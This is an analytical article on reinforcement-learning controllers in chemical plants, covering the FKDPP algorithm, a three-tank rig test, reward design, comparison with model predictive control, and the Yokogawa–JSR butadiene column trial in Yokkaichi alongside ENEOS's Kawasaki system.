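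KL = Σ_a π_new(a | x) · log[ π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x) ]

In the example, the divergence is 0.03 for the step from 50% to 62% and 0.69 for the greedy jump. The algorithm optimizes for both high reward and small divergence, which limits the number of samples it needs, according to Takami and his colleagues at Yokogawa and NAIST. Keeping the divergence small restricts how much the policy changes between rounds of training. It doesn't limit how far the valve travels, because a policy that opens a valve fully can be almost identical to the policy before it.

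### Working with real measurements

The formula requires the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities aren't available from a plant, so the software uses records instead. It runs a trial with the current policy and stores every state, move, reward and next state. It then calculates an updated preference from each record and fits a function to all these preferences. That function determines the policy for the next trial.

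A lookup table would never fill up. Six readings, each rounded to one of ten bands, already give a million combinations. A kernel gets around this by measuring how alike two situations are. A common choice gives 1 for identical situations and falls toward 0 along a bell curve as they grow apart. The software then estimates the preference in a situation it has never met from the ones it has:

Ψ(x, a) ≈ Σᵢ θᵢ · k( (x, a), (xᵢ, aᵢ) )

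where k is the kernel, each (xᵢ, aᵢ) is a state and move from the records, and θᵢ is a weight that the fit determines. If opening the valve worked well at a level of 41.3%, the estimate for 41.4% will be nearly the same without a separate trial.

The method slows down as records accumulate because fitting the weights directly means comparing every record with every other one, so six thousand records require 36 million comparisons. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) replaced the exact kernel with the Fast-food approximation, which uses a fixed number of random features regardless of the number of records. They named the resulting algorithm Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming (FFDPP). Yokogawa counts this work among the steps that made FKDPP practical, so part of the evidence for FKDPP comes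 from a closely related algorithm.

### Splitting the action across valves

The factorial form deals with the moves. Suppose each valve has five possible moves at every step: down a lot, down a little, stay, up a little, up a lot. One valve gives five choices. Two valves together give 5 × 5 = 25 joint choices, and 13 valves give 5¹³, which is about 1.2 billion. The software would need a preference for each of them in every state. If it keeps a separate set of preferences for each valve instead, two valves need 10 and 13 valves need 65. The probability of a joint move is then the product of the probabilities for each valve:

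π(a₁, a₂, … | x) = π₁(a₁ | x) · π₂(a₂ | x) · …

However, separate policies can't represent every way in which valves depend on each other. In some states, raising both steam and reflux or lowering both might work equally well, while raising one and lowering the other upsets the column. Two separate policies that each choose "raise" half the time would then choose opposite actions half the time. During training, a slight preference for raising or lowering in one policy will usually lead the other to the same choice, but this isn't guaranteed. *Local control is all you need*, which also divides control of a vinyl acetate plant among local policies, adds a mechanism for the policies to share their actions and pass messages to one another.

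An engineer can also limit the number of preferences by grouping valves. If four valves form two strongly linked pairs, a joint policy for each pair needs 25 + 25 = 50 preferences in total, against 625 for one joint policy over all four valves and 20 for four separate policies. This grouping requires knowing which valves are linked. In their 2018 Japanese press release, *プラントの自動最適化運転に活用可能な強化学習技術を開発*, Yokogawa and NAIST say they built Yokogawa's knowledge of how control loops depend on one another into the new algorithm. FKDPP therefore starts with some of the process knowledge that people often contrast with learning from data.

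### The simulated vinyl acetate plant

The simulated plant in these papers makes vinyl acetate monomer, which is used in glues and paints, from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. Its eight sections run from the feed and the reactor to a distillation column and a decanter, which separates two liquids by density. Unused ethylene and acetic acid go back to the start, so a disturbance in one section can travel round the plant and return. Researchers from universities, chemical companies and Omega Simulation, a Yokogawa subsidiary, built the model as a shared test problem with realistic operating troubles.

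In 2018 Yokogawa and NAIST used FKDPP to control four interacting valves in the distillation section. They reported that it far outperformed both the existing control system and manual operation. Their release gives no figures for production, energy or the number of trials, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The 2020 experiment covered the whole plant. Zhu and colleagues report that FFDPP learned a stable policy with reasonable computing effort and made more vinyl acetate, but they claim only comparable performance to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. That comparison is more useful because the model-based controller is also designed to increase production. Ordinary control loops and people at a simulator are fairly easy to beat on production because they have no such aim built in.

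Zhu and colleagues stress that their method needed no knowledge of the model. However, every sample the algorithm learned from was generated by a simulator, which first had to be written using the model's equations.

Another group gave its software much less authority over the same plant. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation and Deep Reinforcement* (2019) deals with recovery from a fault that changes the ethylene feed pressure. The researchers did most of the difficult search by hand before the learning began, using a knowledge base about the plant to work out what an operator should adjust. They chose only the setpoint of the PID loop that holds the vaporizer's pressure by changing the flow of fresh ethylene. The RL software read seven sensors around that section and chose a new setpoint at each step, while the PID loop still moved the valve.

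The small number of learning trials has since become a selling point. FKDPP needs about 30 trials on a simulator to produce a robust control model, according to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine drawing on Yokogawa. That is very few for RL, though each trial is a whole run of the process with hundreds of moves. The count also leaves out failed attempts. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later study on the simulated vinyl acetate plant, states that much of the time spent setting up an RL algorithm goes to adjusting its parameters by trial and error. It proposes a method designed to improve the policy at every round even when the parameters are poor.

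### The three-tank rig

Takami and colleagues tested the approach on a real rig that Yokogawa uses to train control engineers. A pump lifts water from a reservoir to the highest of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the lowest and back to the reservoir. One valve controls the flow into the top tank, and the task is to hold the level in the bottom tank at 30%. That level responds to the valve only after a delay, which makes it hard to control by hand. Yokogawa and JSR (2022) date the experiment to 2019 in their account of the later field trial, which used a column owned by JSR, a chemical company.

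The software on the rig was KDPP, the version without the factorial part, since a single valve has nothing to split. It ran on a small industrial controller. Every two seconds it read the three levels, the flow in the main pipe, the flow in a second pipe for disturbances, and the valve's opening. It then chose to change the opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward at each step was

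R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level of the bottom tank in percent. The reward is 3 at the target and drops by 0.1 for every point of error in either direction.

Each trial lasted 200 steps, or 400 seconds, and began once the bottom tank had drained completely. The software updated its policy after each trial. Training ended after 30 trials, or 6,000 valve moves, and took about four hours, including 3 hours 20 minutes of running. Takami and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times. They also varied the software's input, giving it either one reading per step or four readings half a second apart (24 numbers in total).

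| Controller | Data per step | Time to settle within ±5% of the target | Average level after that (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Level of the bottom tank | 208 s | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one reading | 6 numbers | Did not settle | 26.56% ± 11.95 |
| KDPP, four readings | 24 numbers | 82 s | 31.36% ± 1.49 |

With four readings, the learned controller reached the target in well under half the time and hardly overshot it. It opened the valve fully early on and began to close it before the level reached 30%, so it had learned the delay between valve and tank. People chose how many readings the controller received, and with only one it failed, probably because a single reading gives the height of the water but not whether it is rising or falling. Bloor and colleagues describe a simulated polymer reactor in which researchers likewise added past data to the state to cope with delays.

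The PID loop took so long because it overshot, and a gentler tuning might have closed some of the gap. Takami and colleagues tuned it by the ultimate sensitivity method, which dates from 1942 and tends to produce settings that overshoot. An engineer raises the gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then calculates the settings from that gain and the period of the oscillation. The PID loop was also more accurate in the end. Its average level was 0.04 points from the target, while the learned controller's was 1.36 points too high. An error that size lowered the learned controller's reward by only 0.14 out of a possible 3 at each step, so training only weakly favored correcting it, and the smallest move of one point may have been too coarse to do so. The KDPP policy also has no equivalent of the integral term, which removes such lasting errors in a PID loop.

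Every published run also began with an empty tank and aimed for 30%. The rig has a second pipe for creating disturbances, but the paper has no results for a disturbance, a different target or a return to normal after someone moves the valve by hand, which are events that make up much of an operator's work. The experiment does show that an algorithm of this family can learn a simple, slow task on real pumps and valves in an afternoon, when failure only wastes some water.

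### Writing the reward

The rig's reward had one aim. A distillation column has several that pull against each other, and an engineer must decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Take a column that has to deliver acetone at 94% purity, with invented numbers for everything else. The reward at each step could be

r = −(20·q + 0.5·d + 3·s)

where q is how many percentage points the purity falls short of 94, d is how many points the reboiler level is from its target, and s is the steam flow in tonnes per hour. Every term is a cost, so the best reward is the one closest to zero.

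The column can be run in two ways. The first gives 94.2% purity, with the level 2 points off and steam use of 5 tonnes an hour, so r = −(0 + 1 + 15) = −16. The second gives 93% purity, with the level exactly right and steam use of 4 tonnes an hour, so r = −(20 + 0 + 12) = −32. Training will lead to the first. If the engineer gives purity a weight of 2 instead of 20, the first still scores −16, but the second scores −(2 + 0 + 12) = −14. The software will then learn to make acetone too impure to sell, even though the algorithm is working correctly.

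The wrong units can cause the same problem. If the formula receives the level as a fraction (0.20) instead of in percentage points (20), the penalty for a reboiler dangerously far from its target level is 0.1 per step instead of 10. Saving a tenth of a tonne of steam earns a reward of 0.3, so the software would accept the dangerous level to save the steam.

Even with the sensible weights, the reward gives no credit for purity above 94% and always penalizes steam use, so training will push the column to exactly 94.0%, where the next rain shower will take it out of specification. Engineers would add a margin, for instance by penalizing any purity below 94.3%. They would probably also add a penalty for moving valves, which both this reward and the one on the rig leave out. Without it, a policy can move a valve back and forth all day for a tiny gain.

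A penalty in the reward, however heavily weighted, does not guarantee that a learned controller will stay within a limit. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes hard constraints as a major open challenge for RL in process control. Some algorithms treat limits separately from the reward, but Bloor and colleagues warn that the usual framework satisfies them only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. If nine runs peak at 40 kmol in the reboiler and one peaks at 60, the average of 42 is below a trip limit of 51.76, but the plant has still tripped once. Even requiring a limit to hold with 99% probability at each step allows about 14 violations a day at one step a minute. Plants therefore put fixed limits and filters around a learned controller instead of relying on the reward.

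### Learning to adjust other controllers

Much recent research uses RL for more limited tasks than moving valves. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* uses it to improve an operating recipe, the prescribed steps and values for making a product, which people can read and check. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022) is part of the research on using RL to tune PID loops. Bloor and colleagues explain that the software trains offline on a wide range of simulated processes so that it can quickly find good settings for one it has never seen. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) puts the PID formula inside the learned policy. Bloor and colleagues report that this design improves performance and robustness and needs less data.

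These designs should be easier to trust, because an engineer can read a learned gain, compare it with the old one and change it back if it turns out badly. A policy that maps 24 readings to a valve move has no single number to check. The PID formula also includes the integral term that the rig's controller lacked. But a PID loop handles only one error at a time, no matter how well it is tuned, and this limits what the software can achieve. The limit would matter most when valves interact strongly, as the four on the vinyl acetate column do.

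RL can also sit above an MPC, as in a system by Bloor and colleagues where RL sets an economic schedule and the MPC carries it out within limits. Their survey also describes a design by Zhang and Li in which the learning software keeps updating the MPC's model as the real process changes, for example when a catalyst wears out.

### Comparison with model predictive control

At each step, an MPC uses its model to compare sequences of moves over a period such as the next hour. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the stated limits, makes only the first move, measures the result and calculates again. An RL policy does its heavy computation during training, so it can then compute a move from the current state almost at once.

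*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, argues that RL training produces a rule covering every state, whereas optimization produces one sequence of moves for the current state. It also argues that RL does most of its computing offline, and that when the process is uncertain, the optimization problem in MPC often grows too large to solve in time. Bloor and colleagues add that MPC struggles with strongly nonlinear models and discrete choices.

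The published comparisons with model-based control are few and mixed, and the three-tank experiment did not include MPC. Zhu and colleagues found FFDPP about as good as model-based control. In a study of batch bioprocesses by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, which Bloor's survey covers, RL did better than a nonlinear MPC. The researchers trained a policy on an approximate model and then let it continue learning on the true process. They attribute its better performance to better handling of uncertainty and model errors. A fair comparison would also update the MPC's model with data from the same runs. Shared benchmarks such as *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated processes for testing controllers, make such comparisons easier to set up.

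A good MPC may well do everything the learned controller did in these simulations. Anyone who trains RL on a simulator already has a model of the plant, and an MPC could use a model too. The MPC would treat limits as constraints, so no one would have to weigh a penalty for violating them against steam use. MPC theory also gives conditions under which the loop stays stable. When the MPC's model is wrong, engineers can compare the predicted temperature with the measured one, while a trained policy gives them only a valve move. Some RL research even relies on MPC. Anandan and colleagues, also in Bloor's survey, inferred a policy for a crystallization process from the decisions of an expert MPC.

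Defenders of RL can reply that a simulator is often poorly suited to be the model in an MPC, because it may contain thousands of equations and its vendor may not let customers see them, whereas RL only needs to run it. Engineers could fit a simpler model to the simulator's output and use that in an MPC, but this is extra work, and the simpler model loses some of the behavior that makes the loop difficult to control. Yokogawa also aims FKDPP at loops that PID and APC have failed to automate, which operators would otherwise control by hand.

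Both arguments hold, but for different loops. These results give an operator no reason to replace an MPC that has a decent model in a plant that runs steadily. RL has a better case where the process is strongly nonlinear, a simulator exists and nobody has got an MPC to work. To show that RL is justified there, a supplier would need to publish a serious attempt with MPC on the same loop, and the 2018 and 2019 experiments contain none.

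### What a simulator cannot test

Every simulator differs from its plant, and Bloor and colleagues separate two kinds of error. The structure of a model may be right but its numbers uncertain. For example, a heat exchanger might transfer 10% less heat than the model assumes because deposits have built up inside it. Trainers can deal with this by varying the number during training until the policy works across the whole range. The structure itself may also be wrong. If a column foams and the model has no equation for foam, varying the model's numbers won't reproduce the foaming. Yokogawa and JSR built the model for their trial from the plant's design information, and a column that has run for years no longer matches its design exactly.

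Past operating data can show where a learned controller would have acted differently from an operator, but not how the plant would have responded. This makes the data less useful than a Yokogawa representative suggests in Chemical Processing's podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*. The representative says that the key to FKDPP is avoiding too much dependence on the simulator's accuracy, and that it can work mainly from a process's historical behavior. Yokogawa and JSR did check their trained controller against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. But if an operator opened a steam valve by 2 points and the controller would have opened it by 5, the recorded temperatures show only the plant's response to 2 points. Live data have the same limitation as long as a person is moving the valve, although experienced operators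 can at least say whether they find the proposed moves reasonable.

Sensors are another weak point, since a simulated transmitter always gives the true value unless someone programs it to fail. Dogru's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, lists sensor noise, process anomalies and human involvement among the uncertainties that industrial controllers face. If the rig's level transmitter stuck at 20%, a PID loop would keep opening the valve because the measured level would never rise. Any control engineer can predict this failure, and control systems commonly have checks for faulty signals. A learned controller would receive one frozen reading while others kept changing, a combination absent from its training, and the only way to find out whether it would respond sensibly is to test it.

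With a bell-shaped kernel, a situation five widths of the curve away from every training record has a similarity of about four millionths to the nearest one. The estimated preferences for all moves then shrink to almost zero. Soft-max turns nearly equal preferences into nearly equal probabilities, so a controller with five possible valve moves would choose each about a fifth of the time. This applies to the simplest form of the method, and a supplier could detect such situations and hand the valve back to an operator. Yokogawa and JSR describe their AI as robust enough to handle new situations "to a certain extent". Simulation can measure how well it does so only for the rain, faults and feed changes included in the model.

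## The 2022 trial on a distillation column in Japan

In January 2022, FKDPP began moving two valves on a working distillation column in Yokkaichi, a city in central Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. JSR owned the column until April 2022, when it sold its rubber business to the oil company ENEOS and the business became ENEOS Materials.

Almost all public information about the trial comes from these companies and Yokogawa. JSR gave its most candid account in a report to a government council on industrial safety, which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) summarized in its minutes of 25 March 2022. JSR told the council about difficulties that the companies had left out when they announced their success three days earlier.

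### Two valves that operators moved by hand

Butadiene reaches the column mixed with substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, so a small disturbance can spoil the separation. Waste heat supplies part of the energy at the bottom of the column, and steam, which costs money, supplies the rest. JSR told the council that the waste heat makes temperatures and heat transfer there fluctuate widely.

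Adding heat boils off more liquid, which lowers the liquid level at the bottom of the column, and also changes how much of the heavier substance rises with the lighter one. An operator who corrects the level with heat therefore also disturbs the purity. Rain or a sudden drop in air temperature upsets both the level and the purity. Two valves at the reboiler control the heat. Neither company has explained what flows through each, but one probably admits waste heat and the other steam.

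JSR had tried to automate the valves with PID control and with APC. According to its report to the council, the PID loops couldn't cope with disturbances and the uneven supply of recovered heat, which also made the process too hard to model. Operators therefore set both valves by hand and often had to step in when something disturbed the column. JSR was the customer, so its account carries more weight than a supplier's usual claim that conventional methods fall short. Three Japanese ministries recorded in *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a summary of seven AI reliability assessments, that PID loops and model predictive control (MPC) already ran most of the plant, so JSR presumably had staff who could use both. But JSR hasn't published which APC product it tried, how long it tried or how the controller failed, and a more recent MPC might have coped.

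According to Yokogawa's undated customer account *"A world's first" is now routine*, Keiichiro Kobuchi, a manager in the company's digital business, decided in 2020 that its FKDPP algorithm was ready for a real plant. He approached Masataka Masutani, the head of production engineering at JSR, whom he knew from the committee that drafted METI's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. Masutani and his colleagues suggested the butadiene column. The project began in August 2020 with a METI subsidy. It was one of 31 projects in a program that, according to the ministry's casebook, was meant to improve industrial safety and reduce the number of people needed to maintain it. Because of the pandemic, the two teams met weekly online and in person only at the final debriefing.

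### From the simulator to the valves

Engineers first built a model of the column from its design data, using Omega Simulation's software, and compared its behavior with past operating records. They then trained FKDPP on this model. The simulator ran a month of plant time in a day, and the team repeated the training several times and kept the policy that compared best with the past data. Yokogawa calls this policy the AI control model.

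In the second step, JSR installed the system at the plant and fed it live measurements while people still operated the valves. The team also ran two years of past data through the system and improved it. Yokogawa and JSR checked whether the AI's control was stable, the product would meet its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with the moves the AI proposed.

Operators then spent three months setting the valves to the values the AI gave them, the first time its choices affected the column. The product quality varied, and the level at the bottom of the column swung too much. Engineers analyzed and improved the policy, and JSR went ahead with the steadiest version. JSR told the council that even this version ran high in some respects compared with the operators' own control, but did not specify which measurements it meant.

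The controller trained in the simulator passed the checks on recorded and live data but wasn't good enough for the column. It became good enough after people had tried its moves on the real process for three months and engineers had corrected it, so those months are part of the method for anyone who wants to copy the trial. Neither company has published how many versions the team went through, or whether the corrections changed the simulator, the reward or something else.

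The companies told METI that they sought the operators' cooperation by holding a workshop for everyone involved, explaining what the new system would improve, and addressing, one by one, worries such as its effect on product quality. They also acknowledged that a new technology can temporarily burden the people on site, and that both sides have to be convinced, especially where the site's staff have a strong voice.

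In the third step, the AI sent its values directly to the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to JSR, no one touched either valve during that time. Its measurements again tended to run high, but not by enough to affect quality.

### Control authority at Yokkaichi

The table sets out the six questions of control authority for this system. The last column lists details that neither company has published.

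| Question | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables does it write? | The openings of valves at the reboiler | What flows through each valve |
| How many? | Two | How many measurements the AI reads to set them |
| Over what range? | Keeps the level within ±5% of its target; the 2021 plan limited outputs to the safe operating range | The limits on each valve |
| How fast? | Nothing | The time between moves and the largest single move |
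| Under what conditions? | Ordinary operation in all seasons | Whether it runs during startup and shutdown; what conditions switch it off |
| Who or what can take control back? | Operators, by stopping the AI; existing interlocks and safety systems | How often anyone intervened after the first 35 days; what the valves do when the AI stops |

A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that the model in use operates within ±5% of the target level. That figure describes the result and doesn't limit the AI's actions, so a policy could keep the level in that range and still open a valve much further than an operator would. It's also unclear whether the 5% is a share of the gauge's full range or of the target. If the target is 50 on a gauge from 0 to 100, the band could be 45 to 55 or 47.5 to 52.5. Neither company has explained whether anything happens automatically when the level leaves the band.

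The AI on the column probably adjusts the valves at intervals of minutes, unless the team shortened the interval after manual entry ended. For three months, operators entered the AI's values by hand alongside their other work, which they could hardly have done every two seconds, the interval on the three-tank rig.

The AI's commands pass through the plant's DCS, a Yokogawa CENTUM VP. JSR kept the existing interlocks, and the DCS works alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Yokogawa and JSR also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. JSR, as the owner, assessed the safety of the arrangement and worked out what a real plant would need before using such a controller. The two companies therefore supplied, hosted and approved the experiment themselves, as companies normally do when they change a control system, but no outside engineer has published an opinion on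 whether the limits were right.

A staff member told Yokogawa that operators can switch the AI off whenever there is a problem and run the column from the DCS as they did before. For these two valves, that meant an operator would choose both openings and watch the level. The operators in 2022 were well practiced at this after years of doing it, but each year that the AI runs, more people on shift will have rarely done it.

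### The phone calls

The operators could stop the AI, but during the 35 days several of them called a colleague's cell phone to ask whether it was all right to do so. The colleague told Yokogawa that they were a little nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had already spent three months entering its values by hand, but during that time they could pause over a strange value or refuse it. Now the AI moved the valves whether they agreed or not.

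Yokogawa's account doesn't include the answers to these calls. Since JSR reports that no one touched the valves for 35 days, the AI evidently kept running each time. The operators may only have wanted reassurance. They may also have been reluctant to end a subsidized trial that their company hoped would set a record. They had the authority to stop the AI but asked someone else first, and during a real upset the call would have taken time.

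The calls would be among the most useful data from the trial if the companies had recorded and published them with the time, the state of the column and the AI's next moves. An engineer could then see whether the operators were wrong to worry or the column had been drifting toward trouble and recovered. Without those details, readers know only that the operators were uneasy and the outcome was good.

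Yokogawa and JSR list "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP. Operators could see each valve move, but they apparently couldn't always tell why the AI had made it. The staff now describe this as an advantage, saying that the AI sometimes makes moves no person would think of and that people can learn from watching it. That may well be true, but people can learn the reason for a move only if they or their engineers work it out afterward.

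### Results and their baselines

The best-supported result is product quality. Yokogawa and JSR report that all the butadiene the column made met the product standard and that JSR shipped it. A control policy that had learned nothing useful would have failed to meet that standard within days.

It is harder to tell how much better the AI did than the operators. The companies say it saved the fuel, labor and time that off-specification product wastes, but they haven't published how much of that product the column made before. If operators already kept it on specification 99% of the time, the AI could have saved only a little. JSR told the council that operators had to act less often and that costs fell, and the announcement adds that raw materials turned into product efficiently. None of these claims includes a figure.

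The 35 days also covered only the middle of one winter. After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for almost a year, until ENEOS Materials officially adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the test, and that the AI kept the level stable in both summer and winter without problems. This is much better evidence than the first 35 days, because weather was a main reason earlier controllers had failed. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had published how often operators switched the AI off during the year, since a few short interruptions might not have been counted as problems.

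The project's best-known result is a 40% cut in steam. In its 2023 release, Yokogawa compares this with "conventional manual control", and a footnote limits the comparison to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. The saving is therefore a smaller share of the plant's total steam use, and perhaps of the column's. For example, if the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour and 3 of those went to holding the level, the AI would save 1.2 tonnes, or 12% of the column's total. These figures are invented because the real ones aren't public. Yokogawa's customer account gives the 40% without the footnote. The 2023 release also reports a 40% cut in carbon dioxide emissions, which has the same baseline because it covers only the emissions from that steam.

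A saving of this kind is plausible because steam is usually a steadier source of heat than waste heat, so an operator managing two valves and a fluctuating level will tend to use extra steam to be safe. One staff member told Yokogawa that a person can't operate two valves at the same time but FKDPP can. A controller that adjusts both together can use more of the free waste heat and add steam only to fill the gaps. However, the 40% saving is relative to manual operation, so it measures what JSR gained by automating these valves, and an MPC that worked on them might have saved as much.

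How far the AI goes to save steam depends on its reward function. When the companies announced the adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara, the NAIST professor who developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, called reward function design the key to reinforcement learning and credited the system's reliability to the process knowledge in the reward function. The function is not public, so outsiders can't tell how close to a bad level the AI will go to save energy.

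### "Ran a chemical plant"

Yokogawa and JSR announced that AI had controlled a chemical plant for 35 days. According to the announcement, it controlled the parts of one distillation column that operators had run by hand. The AI moved two valves, while the existing control system continued to run everything else at the Yokkaichi site, including many other columns, reactors, pumps and tanks.

Some of the trade press repeated the larger claim. *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days*, in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, describes a plant "being run autonomously for the first time". Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) refers to the plant in its headline but to a single column in the summary below it. The difference affects how much the trial can prove, because a plant-wide controller would have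 to handle disturbances like those in the simulated vinyl acetate plant, while a controller for one column can leave them to other controllers and to people.

Controlling the two valves was still a serious test, because they were the ones JSR had failed to automate and an error could have spoiled the product or upset the column. But the result supports a narrower claim than the headline, namely that a learned controller can take over a small, difficult part of a plant in which everything else already works.

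### "World first"

Yokogawa based its 2022 claim to a world first on a survey it carried out in February 2022, the month the trial ended. It hasn't published the survey's method or the other cases it considered. Control Global's *Yokogawa, JSR run chemical plant with AI for 35 days* (2022) attributed the claim to the companies.

At the same council meeting, ENEOS reported that its own AI had already run a butadiene unit for two days without anyone operating a valve, which is a reason for caution about Yokogawa's claim to be first. Yokogawa could answer that ENEOS's two-day run was a demonstration, whereas its own 35-day run was operation, or that the two systems write to the plant in different ways. Under either answer, the claim would depend on how "first" is defined. A week later, ENEOS's purchase of the rubber business brought both projects into the same group of companies.

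Yokogawa also claimed that the 2023 adoption was the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for the direct control of a plant. This time an outside company, IoT Analytics, had searched public sources. That is better evidence than a supplier's own survey, but the search could find only what companies choose to publish, and plants have commercial reasons to keep a good control method secret. Both claims could fairly be described as "first publicly announced".

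### The same model or a new one

A learned controller is useful to a plant only if it keeps working as equipment wears and engineers replace parts at every shutdown. In March 2022, JSR told the council that it did not yet know how much such changes would affect the AI.

A year later, the companies listed four benefits, one of which was that the same AI control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. Matsubara said this implied robustness, and European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* repeated his remark that the model could be applied "as is". In its later customer account, however, Yokogawa writes that a new, even more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Its engineers had modified the model using information on how the AI had behaved and data analyses from the customer.

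Both statements can be true. The engineers may have improved the policy with data from before the shutdown, then found that it worked on the modified plant without further changes, which would support the claim of robustness. The companies may instead have used "the same model" loosely for a series of versions of one design, which would undermine the claim because the engineers would have adjusted the controller at about the same time as the plant changed. They may also have had a different, smaller shutdown in mind. It would help to know what the modifications were, since a new valve at the reboiler would test the policy far more than a repaired pump elsewhere.

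Less than ten weeks passed between the end of the first run on 21 February and the end of April, and the shutdown took up some of that time. If the new version drew on that 35-day run, as it probably did, operators can't have spent another three months entering its values by hand before it took over the valves. The team may have judged that a modest update to a proven controller needed less checking, which would be reasonable if the update was modest. But manual entry had exposed the faults in the original, and neither company has described what checks replaced this step for the new version.

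### Still in use

According to Yokogawa's customer account, the AI still controls the two valves and has become a routine part of operations. One staff member puts its reliability at 100%, but his colleagues want to hold the level within about ±2% of the target, which they expect to reduce the operators' work further. They are building a new model to do this and plan to return to the present one if it fails. Operators might then not have to take over at all when an update goes badly.

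The account is undated, so it shows only that the system remained in use after its official adoption in 2023. Continued use by a paying customer is probably the best evidence in the case. A company can issue a flattering release about a 35-day trial, but it has little reason to keep a controller on a butadiene column if operators have to intervene every week.

No independent or peer-reviewed account of the trial seems to exist. The peer-reviewed work on FKDPP and related algorithms concerns simulations, and the trade reports follow the companies' press releases. Van der Bijl, whose conference abstract presents the project as proof that reinforcement learning can control a plant directly, works for Yokogawa's American subsidiary. The minutes of the ministry's council are the most revealing source, but they too rely on JSR's own account.

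ENEOS Materials would like to use the same approach in the downstream polymerization plant, where butadiene becomes rubber, though its staff expect that to be difficult. They have also held a workshop for younger colleagues, who suggested more places to use FKDPP than the organizer had expected.

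## Other plants where AI moves valves directly

Six weeks before the Yokkaichi trial began, the oil company ENEOS announced that an AI system had run part of its Kawasaki refinery, near Tokyo, for two days. ENEOS has since put such systems into continuous operation on two units there, and in 2025 Aramco, the Saudi oil company, commissioned a group of FKDPP controllers at a gas plant. These systems appear to control more of their plants than the Yokkaichi system, which controlled two valves, but the companies have published less about how well they work.

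### Two days at Kawasaki

ENEOS developed its system with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, and first tried it on a butadiene extraction unit. Such units usually add a solvent that holds back the butadiene while the other hydrocarbons boil off. Further equipment then separates the butadiene from the solvent, which returns to the start. Because the solvent circulates, an error in one column soon affects the next.

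According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021), the AI monitored 25 factors, including temperature, pressure, flow and the condition of the product, and adjusted 12 valves for two consecutive days. METI subsidized the work, as it did at Yokkaichi.

Two days include several shifts and two nights, but no change of season and little time for deposits to build up in the equipment. The companies don't explain how they chose the days, and a calm weekend would have been a much easier test than two days with a change in the feed. They published a chart of one product property. One curve, the AI's forecast if nobody had moved a valve, rises above the upper limit. The other curve, with the AI in control, stays within the range. This is weak evidence that the AI did better than people, because the first curve is the software's own forecast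 and an experienced operator would also have moved a valve.

### Forecasting instead of a policy

The forecast in that chart marks the main difference from FKDPP. Preferred Networks describes a system that predicts future sensor values and the valve operations they require, using past records supplemented by simulated data. The announcement doesn't explain how the system turns a forecast into a valve opening, but the usual method has two steps. A model first predicts each important measurement, for instance half an hour ahead:

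ŷ = f(recent sensor readings, recent valve openings, planned valve openings)

Training adjusts f until its predictions match what the records show happened next. No reward is involved. The software then compares possible valve moves and picks the one with the lowest cost:

J = Σᵢ wᵢ · (ŷᵢ − targetᵢ)² + Σⱼ vⱼ · (Δuⱼ)²

Here Δuⱼ is the planned change in the opening of valve j, and the weights w and v set how much errors and valve movement matter. For example, suppose a temperature has a target of 80°C and a limit of 85°C, the cooling valve is 40% open, and the weights are 1 and 0.2. The model predicts 87°C if the valve stays where it is, 83°C at 45% open and 79°C at 50%. The first option breaks the limit. The weighted total is 9 + 5 = 14 for the second and 1 + 20 = 21 for the third, so the software opens the valve to 45%. Nine valves with five possible moves each give about two million combinations,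 so the software needs an efficient search method.

An FKDPP policy makes no forecast while it runs. With a forecasting system, engineers can tell that the model no longer fits the plant when the gap between predicted and measured temperature grows. They can also change a target or limit and the next calculation will use it, whereas a policy has to learn a new target unless the target was one of its inputs in training. In these respects the forecasting method resembles MPC, but its model is learned from data instead of identified by engineers through plant tests.

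The phrase "valve operation requirements" could also mean that the model predicts the valve opening a skilled operator would have chosen. Such a model would imitate operators and could hardly outperform the best of them. But the system also forecasts what would happen if nobody acted, which suggests that it does more than imitate.

The difference from RL has also narrowed. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes a way of preparing FKDPP in which software builds the simulator from two years of plant records and the algorithm then trains on it. Under this procedure, both methods start with a model learned from past plant data, but the forecasting system uses its model at every step while controlling the plant, whereas FKDPP uses its model only in training.

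Both are therefore affected by a problem with plant records. Operators open a cooling valve because a temperature is rising, so the records show wide-open valves alongside high temperatures. A model that learns only this correlation may predict that opening the valve heats the column. Records also contain no examples of moves that operators never make. In a simulator, engineers can open a valve when the process doesn't call for it and see what happens, which is probably why ENEOS and Preferred Networks added simulated data.

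### Continuous operation since 2023

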